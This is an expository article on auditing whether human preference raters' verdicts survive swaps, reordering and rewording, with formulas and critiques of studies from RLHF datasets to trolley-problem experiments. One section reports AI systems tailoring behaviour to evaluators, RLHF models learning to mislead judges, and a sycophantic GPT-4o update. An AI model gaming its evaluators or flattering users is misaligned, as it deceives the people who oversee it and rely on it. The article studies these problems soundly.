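# Testing whether human raters' verdicts survive rewording, reordering and repetition

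## What an invariance audit measures

An invariance audit tests whether a person's verdict stays the same when only something irrelevant to it changes. For example, a rater reads two answers to a question about refinancing a mortgage, with answer A on the left and answer B on the right, and picks A. A week later the same rater reads the same two answers with B on the left, and picks B. If one answer is better than the other, one of the verdicts is wrong, and the auditor (whoever runs the test) doesn't need to know which. The rater picked the left-hand answer both times, which may be a habit or an accident, and much of the work in an audit is telling the two apart.

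A verdict is any recorded judgment of an item, whether a choice between two responses, a rating, or a yes or no. A flip is a verdict that differs between two showings of the same material. A presentation change is the irrelevant thing the auditor alters, which can be the position of the responses, the order of the cases, the wording, the day, or the condition the rater is in.

### Preference labels and reward models

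Developers of AI chatbots collect verdicts like the mortgage one in bulk. A pairwise preference label records one such verdict. It consists of a prompt, two responses, and a mark on the response the rater chose. Developers then fit a reward model to the labels. The model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is higher for responses that raters would tend to choose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust the chatbot so that its responses get higher numbers.

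The standard fit, which Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, also uses, is the Bradley–Terry model. It treats each choice as a noisy reading of a difference in quality:

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses. If they are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of about 2.2 gives the one with the higher reward a 90% chance. The formula has no term for a response's side of the screen, its wording or the time of the rating, so any effect these have on the verdicts can end up in the rewards. Random ordering cancels the effect of position on average, but it can't remove the effect of wording, because a response has the same wording in either position.

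A reward model's accuracy is a poor indicator of bad labels, which is a reason to examine the raters directly. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels at random, a reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred response fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Yet reversing about 16% of the labels halved the margin by which the smaller of two models separated better responses from worse ones (the larger model needed about 33%). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the most widely used datasets the same person seldom rates the same output twice, so existing data rarely show whether a rater's verdict would change.

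### Judging without an answer key

An auditor can mark a rater's verdicts right or wrong if there is an answer key, but none exists for which of two arguments about rent control is better, or for most of what people ask chatbots. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes what an auditor can still test without a key. If certain inputs are related in a known way, their true answers must be related in a corresponding way, even if nobody knows what those answers are. A judge whose answers break that relation has made at least one mistake. The simplest such rule is invariance, which requires equivalent inputs to get the same answer. Software engineers call the general idea metamorphic testing.

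Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 chess positions without pawns or castling, where turning or mirroring the board cannot affect the outcome, and gave them to Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far above human level. In 0.6% of the positions, turning or mirroring the board changed the engine's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. An amateur can see that something is wrong with these evaluations without knowing what the positions are worth.

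A single discrepancy was enough to establish a fault in the engine because it ran in a deterministic mode, but people vary from one occasion to the next, so a single flip establishes little about a human judge. Fluri and colleagues also assume that a true answer exists, even if nobody knows it, and for preferences that assumption is itself in question. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It seems strained to ask which score was the mistake. A better reading, which Ghafouri and colleagues share, is that this rater had no preference and gave a number because the form required one.

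### Why training on approval makes the test more pressing

A system trained to win approval will tend to do whatever wins it. If raters choose a bulleted answer more often than the same answer in plain prose, training can teach the system to use bullets without anyone intending it. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites work showing that raters and reward models favour lists, bold text, links and emojis, as well as responses that match the user's views. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a November 2026 lecture in which Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, said that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

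Researchers dispute how large the effect is in ordinary training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's answers under a time limit, before and after RLHF. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code for the reading-comprehension task cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all. Under those conditions, a model can learn little except how to sound right. When they restored the full text and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups, and without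 human judges, so their results don't refute the whole study, but they do make the original effect sizes a bad guide to normal practice.

They do not dispute the incentive, and they point out that it has already had effects in production. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and it began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of their own conversations. OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, was that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. Chandna and colleagues rightly distinguish these ratings from the verdicts of paid raters, who have less reason to enjoy the flattery.

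Approval and accuracy can diverge. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one chat model several sets of instructions. The version told to put accuracy first kept to correct answers under pressure 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model with no special instructions, but participants found it less respectful and less satisfying. The two versions differed in content as well as manner, so the ratings do not isolate the effect of manner. Isolating it requires changing the manner while keeping the content the same.

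### Content, presentation and state

A verdict depends on the item's content (its claims and evidence), its presentation, the rater's state (such as fatigue, time pressure and practice), and some error. In economics, *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) similarly distinguishes two reasons why people choose inconsistently when they face the same question twice. Either their valuation differs with circumstances, or they misreport a steady preference.

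An audit keeps the content fixed, varies something else, and checks whether the rater's verdict changes. The auditor partly decides what counts as content, and others may dispute that decision. A link to a source is formatting, but it may also be evidence. A confident tone is informative from a colleague who rarely sounds confident, but not from a chatbot that always does. A changed verdict counts against the rater only to the extent that the auditor can defend the claim that what they varied was irrelevant.

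### The flip model

Suppose a rater picks A with probability p at one showing and with probability q at another, and that the two verdicts are independent. A flip happens if the rater picks A and then B, or B and then A:

P(flip) = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Suppose the auditor shows the item twice without changing it, and the rater chooses A with probability 0.9 each time, so p = q = 0.9. Although the rater strongly favours A, the chance of a flip is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the auditor instead rewords the responses for the second showing, and this lowers q to 0.6, the chance of a flip rises to 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42.

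Reporting only that rewording flips 42% of verdicts would be misleading, because a rater with p = q = 0.7, whom the rewording does not affect, also flips 42% of the time. The figure has to be compared with the repeat flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that flip when an item returns unchanged. Subtracting the repeat flip rate from the flip rate under a presentation change gives the excess flips. These are 0.42 − 0.18 = 0.24 for the rater whom the rewording affected, and 0.42 − 0.42 = 0 for the rater whom it did not.

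| p | q | Flip rate under the change | Repeat flip rate | Excess flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The bottom two rows show that the excess can be zero or negative even when a change affects the rater's verdicts. The excess equals (p − q)(2p − 1), which is negative when a change pushes the rater further towards an existing favourite, and zero whenever p is 0.5. In the last row, the rewording moves an undecided rater 40 percentage points towards A, but the excess is still zero. Auditors therefore also look at the direction in which verdicts move, which is part of choosing a test statistic.

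Psychologists who study gambling choices encountered the baseline problem long ago. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, describe an experiment in which 124 students chose twice between a safer and a riskier gamble. In one version both gambles included an 80% chance of $2, and in the other an 80% chance of $100. Under standard expected utility theory, this shared part should make no difference, yet 45 of the students switched. Without repeats, we can't tell how many would have switched if they had faced the identical choice again. Of the 45, 32 switched in one direction and 13 in the other, which suggests a real effect, but such a split can also arise if people make more mistakes on one version than on the other. Birnbaum and Bahra's remedy was to present every choice several times.

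The baseline rate of changed verdicts can be substantial for AI responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days and preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 repeated comparisons.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that verdicts are independent. Raters who recognise an item may repeat their old answer from memory, which hides flips, so auditors leave a washout interval between showings. Moods and passing convictions can also link verdicts given close together. Birnbaum and Bahra assume that a person's true preferences hold steady within a block of trials but may shift between blocks. For example, a rater might prefer A on 60% of days and B on the rest, and never make a slip. Two showings on the same day would never produce a flip, but two on unrelated days would produce one 48% of the time. The repeat flip rate therefore depends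 on the gap between showings, so a fair baseline needs the same gap as the presentation-change test it is compared with.

The repeat also needs to show raters the same item unchanged. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then later saw some pairs again with the sides reversed. A changed rating could therefore have come from the delay or the reversal. No rating moved by more than one point out of five, so this mattered little there, but the design could not have identified the cause of larger changes.

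### How a rater can pass and still be wrong

If a rater always picks whichever response comes first, the verdict never flips on a plain repeat or when the auditor rewords both responses and leaves them in place. Swapping the responses reveals this bias, because the verdict then flips every time (p = 1) but never flips on a plain repeat (q = 0). If a rater answers "yes" to every question of the form "Is this argument sound?", no repeat, reordering or faithful rewording will produce a flip. Detecting this rater requires a control edit, which is a change that should alter the verdict. A rater who tosses a coin flips half the time under all conditions and so shows zero excess flips, as a perfect rater does. Only the repeat flip rate distinguishes the two.

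*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) combines these parts to test language models that grade other models' output. The software generates exact duplicates, paraphrases and layout changes that should not change the grade, and rewrites that should reverse it. An audit of human raters needs much the same mix of items.

A reasonable-looking check can miss a large bias towards whichever reply comes first. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an AI evaluator that gave each ordered pair of replies one score, positive if it favoured the first reply. When the researchers swapped the replies in 100 pairs, the original and swapped scores had a correlation of −0.94, which they took as a sign of good behaviour. But adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, and this evaluator's scores included a constant of about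 1.26 in favour of the first reply. If a pair scores +2.0 in one order and +0.5 in the other, for example, the first reply wins both times. Half the difference between the scores, 0.75, reflects content, and half their sum, 1.25, reflects order.

A rater who passes every test, including the control edits, may still give wrong verdicts or answer a different question from the one the auditor had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative", where someone else reads it as "emotionally supportive". Such a rater can be perfectly consistent, so no consistency check will reveal the misunderstanding. Fixing an inconsistency doesn't guarantee better verdicts either. In tests on language-model judges, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that balancing the positions of the options reliably removed position bias but improved agreement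 with humans only where the bias had been strong.

The most consistent raters are not necessarily the best ones. In a dataset of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent ones. Careful readers may notice more harm, but a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 would also count as consistent, because their scores have hardly any room to vary. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts, and the remaining raters' consistency alone is no reason to think the new majorities are right.

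## Swapping the positions of two responses

A swap test detects raters who always pick the first response. The auditor shows a rater two responses, with A first, and records the verdict. Some time later, after the rater has judged other items, the auditor shows the same pair with B first. "First" can mean on the left, at the top or earlier in reading order, as long as the auditor fixes the meaning in advance. Everything else stays the same, so a left-hand column headed "Response 1" keeps that heading whichever response is in it.

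The items in between provide the washout interval. Showing some pairs only once also helps keep raters from expecting every pair to return. For each pair, a coin toss should decide which order comes first.

### The four outcomes

If the rater has to choose one response each time, the two verdicts can combine in four ways. The last column gives invented results for 100 pairs.

| Outcome | Choice with A first | Choice with B first | Pairs |
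|---|---|---|---|
| A twice | A | A | 48 |
| B twice | B | B | 24 |
| First-shown twice | A | B | 20 |
| Last-shown twice | B | A | 8 |

The position effect is how much more often raters choose a response when it comes first than when it comes second. Call the shares of the four outcomes a, b, f and l, in the order of the table. When A came first, the rater chose it in the "A twice" pairs and the "first-shown twice" pairs, a share of a + f. When A came second, the rater chose it in the "A twice" pairs and the "last-shown twice" pairs, a share of a + l. Therefore:

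position effect = (a + f) − (a + l) = f − l

The same steps for B give (b + f) − (b + l), which is also f − l. In the example, A wins 68 times when it comes first and 56 times when it comes second, while B wins 44 and 32 times. Both differences are 12, which equals f − l, or 20 − 8.

The proof only counts outcomes, so it doesn't assume that the two verdicts are independent or that the rater has a steady preference. The quality of the responses drops out because a and b cancel. The proof also shows that the first-shown response wins (1 + f − l)/2 of all verdicts, so a position effect of 12 points means it wins 56% of the time.

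### Why the flip rate is the wrong number

The sum f + l is the share of pairs on which the verdict flipped, 28% in the example. This figure includes flips caused by slips and changes of mind as well as by position bias. In the flip model, where the rater chooses A with probability p when A is first and q when A is second, f is p(1 − q) and l is q(1 − p). Their difference is p − q, as it should be, but their sum is p + q − 2pq, which can be large even when p and q are equal.

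The two raters in the flip model both flip 42% of the time, but they differ in f − l. One chooses A with probability 0.7 in either order, so f and l are both 0.21 and the position effect is zero. The other chooses A with probability 0.9 when it is first and 0.6 when it is second, so f is 0.36, l is 0.06, and the position effect is 30 points.

Subtracting the repeat flip rate from the flip rate under the swap removes the random part, but the remainder is smaller than the position effect. Suppose the auditor also repeats the pair unchanged in each order and averages the two repeat flip rates. That average is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), and subtracting it leaves (p − q)². A position effect of 30 points therefore produces only 9 points of excess flips, and an effect of 10 points produces only 1. Excess flips are a poor way to find a modest position effect, and f − l is much better.

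Excess flips can reveal position bias that f − l misses when raters' opposing biases cancel out. If half the raters lean 30 points towards the first response and half lean 30 points towards the last, f − l for the whole pool is zero, but the excess is still 9 points. An auditor should therefore compute f − l for each rater as well as for the pool.

### An early swap study with human raters

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran a swap test on people to compare with their tests of language models. They took 25 instructions, mostly questions such as whether basil can cause an excess of vitamin D, and drew 15 random pairs of model answers for each. Showing each pair in both orders gave 30 comparisons per instruction, or 750 in all. They recruited 75 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for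 small tasks, and assigned three to each instruction. Each worker judged all 30 comparisons for their instruction and had to choose the answer that better fitted the question and a reference answer, with no ties allowed. This gave 2,250 verdicts, or 1,125 swapped pairs. They used the same numbers for each of the other biases they tested by altering the material.

They counted a pair as biased only if the worker chose the first-shown answer both times or the last-shown answer both times, so their two order scores are f and l. Simulated random choice gave 0.24 and 0.25. For the human raters they report only the worse of the two scores, 0.20, without saying which direction it was for.

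The figure for the other direction could be anything from 0 to 0.20, so the position effect could favour either position by up to 20 points. Raters with no position bias who favour one answer in each pair with a probability of about 0.72 would score 0.20 in both directions. Raters who always choose the first answer shown on one pair in five, but are otherwise consistent, would score 0.20 in one direction and 0 in the other.

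The raters scored below the random baseline, which shows that they were more consistent than coin-tossing. At most 40% of the swapped pairs can have flipped, compared with 50% for coin-tossing. The score doesn't show that the raters had less position bias than chance, since coin-tossing has no position effect and scores 0.25 in each direction only because it is inconsistent. Even a 40% flip rate would not be alarming by itself, given that 32% of verdicts in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* flipped after three days with nothing changed.

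Koo and colleagues conclude that people show these biases less than language models do on average, but their human comparison doesn't establish this for order. They compare a human score of 0.20 with 0.32 for Vicuna, an open language model. Vicuna scored 0.17 in the other direction, so its position effect was 15 points. The human effect could have been larger or smaller than that.

Two features of the design probably affected the human figure. Each worker saw one question 30 times, and with 15 models supplying the answers, a given answer came up about four times on average. Workers could easily have remembered it and judged it the same way again, which would hide flips. The instructions also told workers to open System A's answer before System B's, so the study can't separate the effect of screen position from that of reading order. Anyone trying to remove the effect, for instance by changing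 the layout, would need to know which of the two mattered.

### A lean in the logs

Preference datasets contain far more verdicts than any audit, so it would be convenient to measure the position effect directly from them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports how often each position won in a dataset that the chip company NVIDIA released for training reward models. Three to five annotators compared the two responses in each task on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The researchers averaged the three annotations that agreed best and rounded the result. Response 2 was preferred in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 percentage points. Tasks where the winner was only slightly better accounted for 3.7 of those points.

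If a coin toss had decided which response went first, neither position would have better responses on average over many pairs, so the lean would estimate the position effect on these combined verdicts. Wang and colleagues can't assume that the responses in both positions were equally good, and they offer two explanations for the lean. Stronger models may have supplied the second response more often, or the annotators may have favoured the response they read last because it was fresher in their minds.

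A small imbalance in where the stronger model's responses appear can look like a recency effect. Suppose the stronger model wins 70% of comparisons, position has no effect, and ties don't occur. If the stronger model's response is second in 56.4% of the pairs, the second response wins 0.564 × 0.7 + 0.436 × 0.3, or 52.6% of the time, which is about 5.1 points more often than the first. An even allocation with a real recency effect of 5.1 points would produce the same totals.

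The annotators' separate helpfulness ratings don't settle whether the second responses were better or only benefited from coming second. Response 2 had the higher rating in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%, which might reflect a real difference in quality. But the annotators gave these ratings with both responses in front of them, just before choosing between them, so recency could have raised both the ratings and the preferences for Response 2. Both explanations also fit the concentration in slight preferences, since position has most influence when two responses are close, and a slightly stronger model would also tend to win by a little.

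More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports on a successor with 40,476 tasks, rated on a scale from −3 to 3 where positive numbers favour the second response. The overall average was −0.003, but coding tasks averaged −0.128, towards the first response, while general, scientific and multilingual tasks leaned slightly towards the second. With 8,857 coding tasks, their average is about six standard errors from zero, so chance is not a plausible cause. The researchers say that uneven sampling and annotator habit are both possible explanations.

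They describe the position bias as low because these averages are small compared with the standard deviation of the preferences, which is about 2. That is a fair reason to think position did little damage to the dataset, but a weaker reason to think the annotators had no position habit, since an uneven allocation of models to positions can hide a habit as easily as it can create the appearance of one.

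### Recent measurements on people

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent effect of speaking order. In the study, 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story, in which one language model accused the true culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The judges were right 63% of the time when the model accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Among the 72 judges who saw debates without deliberate rhetorical tricks, the figures were 75% and 32%.

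The gap is large, but the design can't show that speaking order caused it. The study used only four stories, each with a fixed order. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Liu and colleagues regard this as balanced, but the stories differed in difficulty, with accuracies of 72%, 66%, 51% and 29%. Depending on how the stories are divided into two pairs, the pairs' average accuracies differ by 8, 14 or 29 points. If the stories alone produced those accuracies, a gap of about the observed size could arise with no effect of speaking order. The researchers got their very small p-value by treating the 369 judges as separate pieces of evidence about order, when the comparison really rests on four stories.

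Running every story in both orders would separate the effect of order from the effect of the story. In a debate, though, later speeches answer earlier ones, so swapping the speakers' places would have the judge read replies to arguments they had not yet seen. Writing new speeches would avoid this but change the content. Two finished responses to a prompt are better suited to swapping because neither answers the other.

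*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reversed the order of the two responses for the same raters, who rated how similar the responses were instead of choosing between them. Each of the eight raters saw three pairs again, with at least 12 other items in between. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning.

The researchers also gave each annotator two pairs of identical responses. Of the 48 ratings of these pairs, 46 were the maximum of 5 and the other two were 4. The annotators were therefore reading the responses, so inattention is unlikely to explain the changes on the reversed pairs.

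A preference audit could also use identical pairs to isolate the effect of position. If a rater has to choose between two copies of the same text, the content favours neither, so any consistent preference must come from position. But raters may notice the duplicate and wonder about the auditor's purpose. The test also measures the effect when raters have nothing else to go on, which is probably when it is largest, so the result can't be applied to pairs with a clear winner.

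### When time and position change together

In the homogeneity study, eight of the 24 overall similarity ratings changed when the responses were swapped, but without repeats in the original order, we can't tell how many would have changed anyway. An auditor can easily fix this by returning half the repeated pairs unchanged and half reversed, after the same interval, and comparing how often the ratings change in each half.

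For preference verdicts the loss is smaller, because even a good deal of random inconsistency changes f − l little. Slips unrelated to position add about equally to f and l, so the subtraction removes them. A steady drift over time is a bigger problem. Suppose A is always the new model's response and always comes first in the first session, and the raters' preference for the new model grows by 10 points by the second session. A then does better in second place than it otherwise would, and the measured position effect is 10 points too low. If half the pairs start with B first, the same drift makes their measured effect 10 points too high, and the errors cancel. This is why a coin toss should decide which order a rater sees first.

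This solution doesn't work for similarity ratings. A rating of 4 has no first-shown or last-shown winner, so a change from 4 to 3 can't count towards f or l.

### Measures from work on automated judges

Much of the vocabulary for swap tests comes from studies of language models that act as judges. The measures in these studies also apply to human raters, although the results don't. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) defines three of these measures.

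To measure repetition stability, the auditor shows each item several times, unchanged and in the same order, finds the share of showings that gave the most common verdict, and averages that share over items. With two showings per item, repetition stability equals 1 minus half the repeat flip rate. Position consistency, a + b, is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same response in both orders.

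Preference fairness describes the direction of the lean, and its definition looks more complicated than it is. Let F be the number of pairs on which the judge chose the first-shown response twice, and L the number on which it chose the last-shown response twice. Shi and colleagues multiply each count by its share of the flipped pairs and subtract:

L × L/(F + L) − F × F/(F + L) = (L² − F²)/(F + L) = L − F

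They then rescale the result so that 1 means always choosing the last-shown response and −1 means always choosing the first-shown one. If choices are forced and these two extremes are the limits of the scale, this means dividing by the number of pairs. Preference fairness is then l − f, the position effect with its sign reversed.

| Rater | Repetition stability (two showings) | Position consistency | Preference fairness |
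|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better response | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always picks the first response | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |

Position consistency is the only column that separates all three raters, and it does so only because they are pure cases. A rater who mixes good judgment with a position habit can also have a position consistency of 0.5. An audit should report all three measures or, better, the four shares and the repeat flip rate, from which a reader can calculate the rest.

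When raters say how much better a response is, the auditor can use the size of the verdicts as well as their direction. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, split a pair of swapped scores into a stable difference and an order residual. Let s(A,B) be the score when A comes first, with positive numbers favouring whichever response comes second:

stable difference = (s(A,B) − s(B,A))/2

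order residual = (s(A,B) + s(B,A))/2

Suppose a human rater gives +1 when B is second and +2 when A is second. On a forced choice this would count as "last-shown twice", and the auditor would learn nothing about the responses. The scores, however, give a stable difference of −0.5, a slight preference for A, and an order residual of 1.5 towards the second position. For one pair the residual also includes the rater's random error, so only the average over many pairs estimates a position effect. If the auditor scores plain choices as +1 for the second response and −1 for the first, the average residual is l − f, the same result as from the four outcomes.

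### What to do with a flipped pair

If a rater prefers a different response after the positions are swapped, anyone using the verdicts as labels has to decide how to label that pair. This decision isn't necessary in an audit that only describes the raters.

When a rater's verdict changes after the swap, one option is to record a tie. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) does this with an automated judge, counting a win only if the same response wins in both orders and a tie otherwise. This sets a high bar for a win, but a tie can be misleading because it doesn't show that the responses are equally good. A rater who always picks the first response will produce a tie on every pair. A reward model trained to treat such ties as equality will push the two rewards together without good reason. It is safer to record no verdict for the pair unless the rater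 is known not to have a strong position bias.

Another option is to average over the two orders, as *MEDit-Bench* (2026) does for judgments of edited videos. When raters only pick a winner, each response in a flipped pair gets half a win, so the overall win rates are the same as if the pair were recorded as a tie and ties counted half. The two rules differ when raters give graded scores, because averaging keeps any score difference that is stable across both orders, while recording a tie discards it.

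Averaging over both orders removes the advantage of being first, but it also shrinks real differences. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) notes that if every pair appears in both orders, a judge who always takes the first text gives each side a score of exactly 0.5. Most raters will be less extreme. If a rater decides 40% of pairs by position, and A wins 80% of the rest on content, A's average win rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 68%, which is 18 points above an even split instead of 30. This matters when different groups of raters judge different models, because the group with the stronger position habit will pull its model's win rate closer to 50%.

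The last option for a flipped pair is to ask the rater a third time, and the auditor can choose at random which response goes first. This works well for the rater who chooses A with probability 0.9 when it is first and 0.6 when it is second. A single verdict in a random order favours A 75% of the time, and settling flipped pairs with a third verdict raises this to about 86%. For the rater who always picks the first response, the third verdict depends only on the auditor's random choice of order, so the resulting two-to-one majority is not evidence that either response is better.

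Showing the pair in both orders again avoids this but requires a fourth verdict. The rater who always picks the first response will flip again, leaving the pair unresolved. Of the flipped pairs from the rater who leans towards A, about 54% will go to A twice, 4% will go to B twice, and the remaining 42% will flip again. If the auditor needs an answer on those, asking a different rater is better than showing them to the same rater a fifth time.

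## Giving different raters the cases in different orders

A rater who sees the same pair twice may remember it, which makes a swap test harder to interpret. An auditor can avoid this problem by showing each rater the material only once and comparing raters who saw it in different orders. A coin toss decides each rater's order. Apart from the order, the groups then differ only by chance, so if their verdicts differ by more than chance can explain, the order caused the difference.

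This between-rater design suits a queue of separate cases, each with its own verdict. With two cases, half the raters judge A and then B, and the other half judge B and then A. The auditor compares the verdicts on A from raters who saw it first with those from raters who saw it second, and does the same for B.

### Place in the sequence and carry-over

A case's position in the sequence can affect its verdict regardless of what the earlier cases were, for instance because raters get stricter or more tired as they go on. Carry-over occurs when a particular case changes how the rater reads the next one. For example, a mediocre answer about tenancy law may look good after a terrible one.

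Two orders can't fully separate these effects, because everyone who judges A second has just judged B. Suppose that coming second adds t to any rating, that seeing B first adds a further c_B to the rating of A, and that seeing A first adds c_A to the rating of B:

shift in A when it comes second = t + c_B

shift in B when it comes second = t + c_A

Subtracting one shift from the other removes t and leaves c_B − c_A, so unequal shifts show that there is carry-over. Equal shifts could come from place, from carry-over of the same size in both directions, or from both.

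More cases give the auditor more to work with. Four cases have 24 possible orders, but four orders are enough for every case to occupy every place once and to follow every other case once:

| Group | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each column contains all four cases, so with equal groups the column averages show the effect of place. The auditor estimates carry-over by comparing the verdicts that come right after A with those that come right after B, C or D. The auditor can't separate the two effects for any single case, since A, for example, comes second only after D. Separating them across cases works only if place adds the same amount to every case. The square also balances only the immediately preceding case, so it doesn't control for effects from earlier ones. No such square exists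 for three cases, so the auditor has to use all six orders.

### Philosophers and the trolley problem

The best-known order experiments on expert judges come from moral philosophy, where philosophers treat verdicts on imaginary cases as evidence but have no answer key to check them against. In the trolley problem, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In the Switch case, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, someone can stop it by shoving a person into its path.

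Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave such cases to philosophers, other academics and non-academics in varying orders. Schwitzgebel (2011) reports how many in each group gave Switch and Push the same rating:

| Group | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophy PhDs with competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |
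| Other academics | 55% | 71% |
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |

People who have just condemned the push tend to judge the switch more harshly to match, but people who have just accepted the switch mostly don't judge the push more leniently. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argue more generally that order changes verdicts only on acts that people normally accept, and only right after an act that they reject. If so, an auditor who shuffles uncontroversial cases could find no order effect and wrongly conclude that the raters aren't susceptible to one.

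Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited by email from university departments in the United States and analysed responses from 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two trolley cases in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One case was always Switch, and the other was either Push or a variant called Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor that drops the victim into the boxcar's path without anyone touching them.

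| Case | Mean when first | Mean when second | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

Here d is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. Participants rated Switch worse when it came second, but rated Push and Drop slightly better when they did. A position effect that was the same for every case couldn't move ratings in opposite directions, so at least part of this must be carry-over. The small shifts in Push and Drop also suggest that the pattern Wiegmann and colleagues describe is a strong tendency with exceptions. The share of participants who rated Push and Switch the same rose from 24% with Switch first to 45% with Push first. For Drop and Switch, it rose from 46% with Switch first to 70% with Drop first.

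### Reflection and expertise

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to reflect before each answer, by considering arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions of the case or other ways of describing it. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds before seeing the question. They took a median of 98 seconds over the first trolley case, compared with 49 seconds for everyone else, and they rated the two cases the same 39% of the time instead of 54%. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that reflection reduced the effect of order.

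They also did not find smaller order effects among philosophers who already knew the trolley problem (77% of them), said they had held a stable opinion on it (40%), or called themselves experts on it (20%). Among 99 philosophy professors specialising in ethics, the share giving the same rating to both cases ranged from 26% to 56% depending on the order.

These null results are less conclusive than they seem. For the same-rating measure, Schwitzgebel and Cushman report a 95% chance of detecting an interaction with an odds ratio of 1.23. (An odds ratio is how many times larger the odds of an answer are in one group than in another.) That interaction is larger than it looks, because their model codes each variable as +1 or −1, which makes the order effect in one group 1.23⁴, or about 2.3, times as large as in the other. In the whole sample, order multiplied the odds of giving the same rating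 by about 2.6. The study would almost certainly have detected an interaction if expertise had nearly abolished the order effect, but could easily have missed one if expertise had cut the effect in half.

Philosophers did show a trend towards smaller effects on this measure (p = 0.08). Among those who weren't ethics specialists, the share moved only from 42% to 52%. Expertise in ethics probably doesn't explain the smaller effect, since the specialists' share shifted by 30 points, though that figure is rough with only 99 people. It seems fair to conclude that expertise doesn't remove the order effect, and that nobody yet knows whether it weakens it.

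### The wording test

The same participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one disaster, a disease would kill 800 people. In the "saved" version, Program A saves 200 of them, and Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving none. The "die" version gives equivalent numbers as deaths. Each participant saw one version of each kind, about different disasters, in random order.

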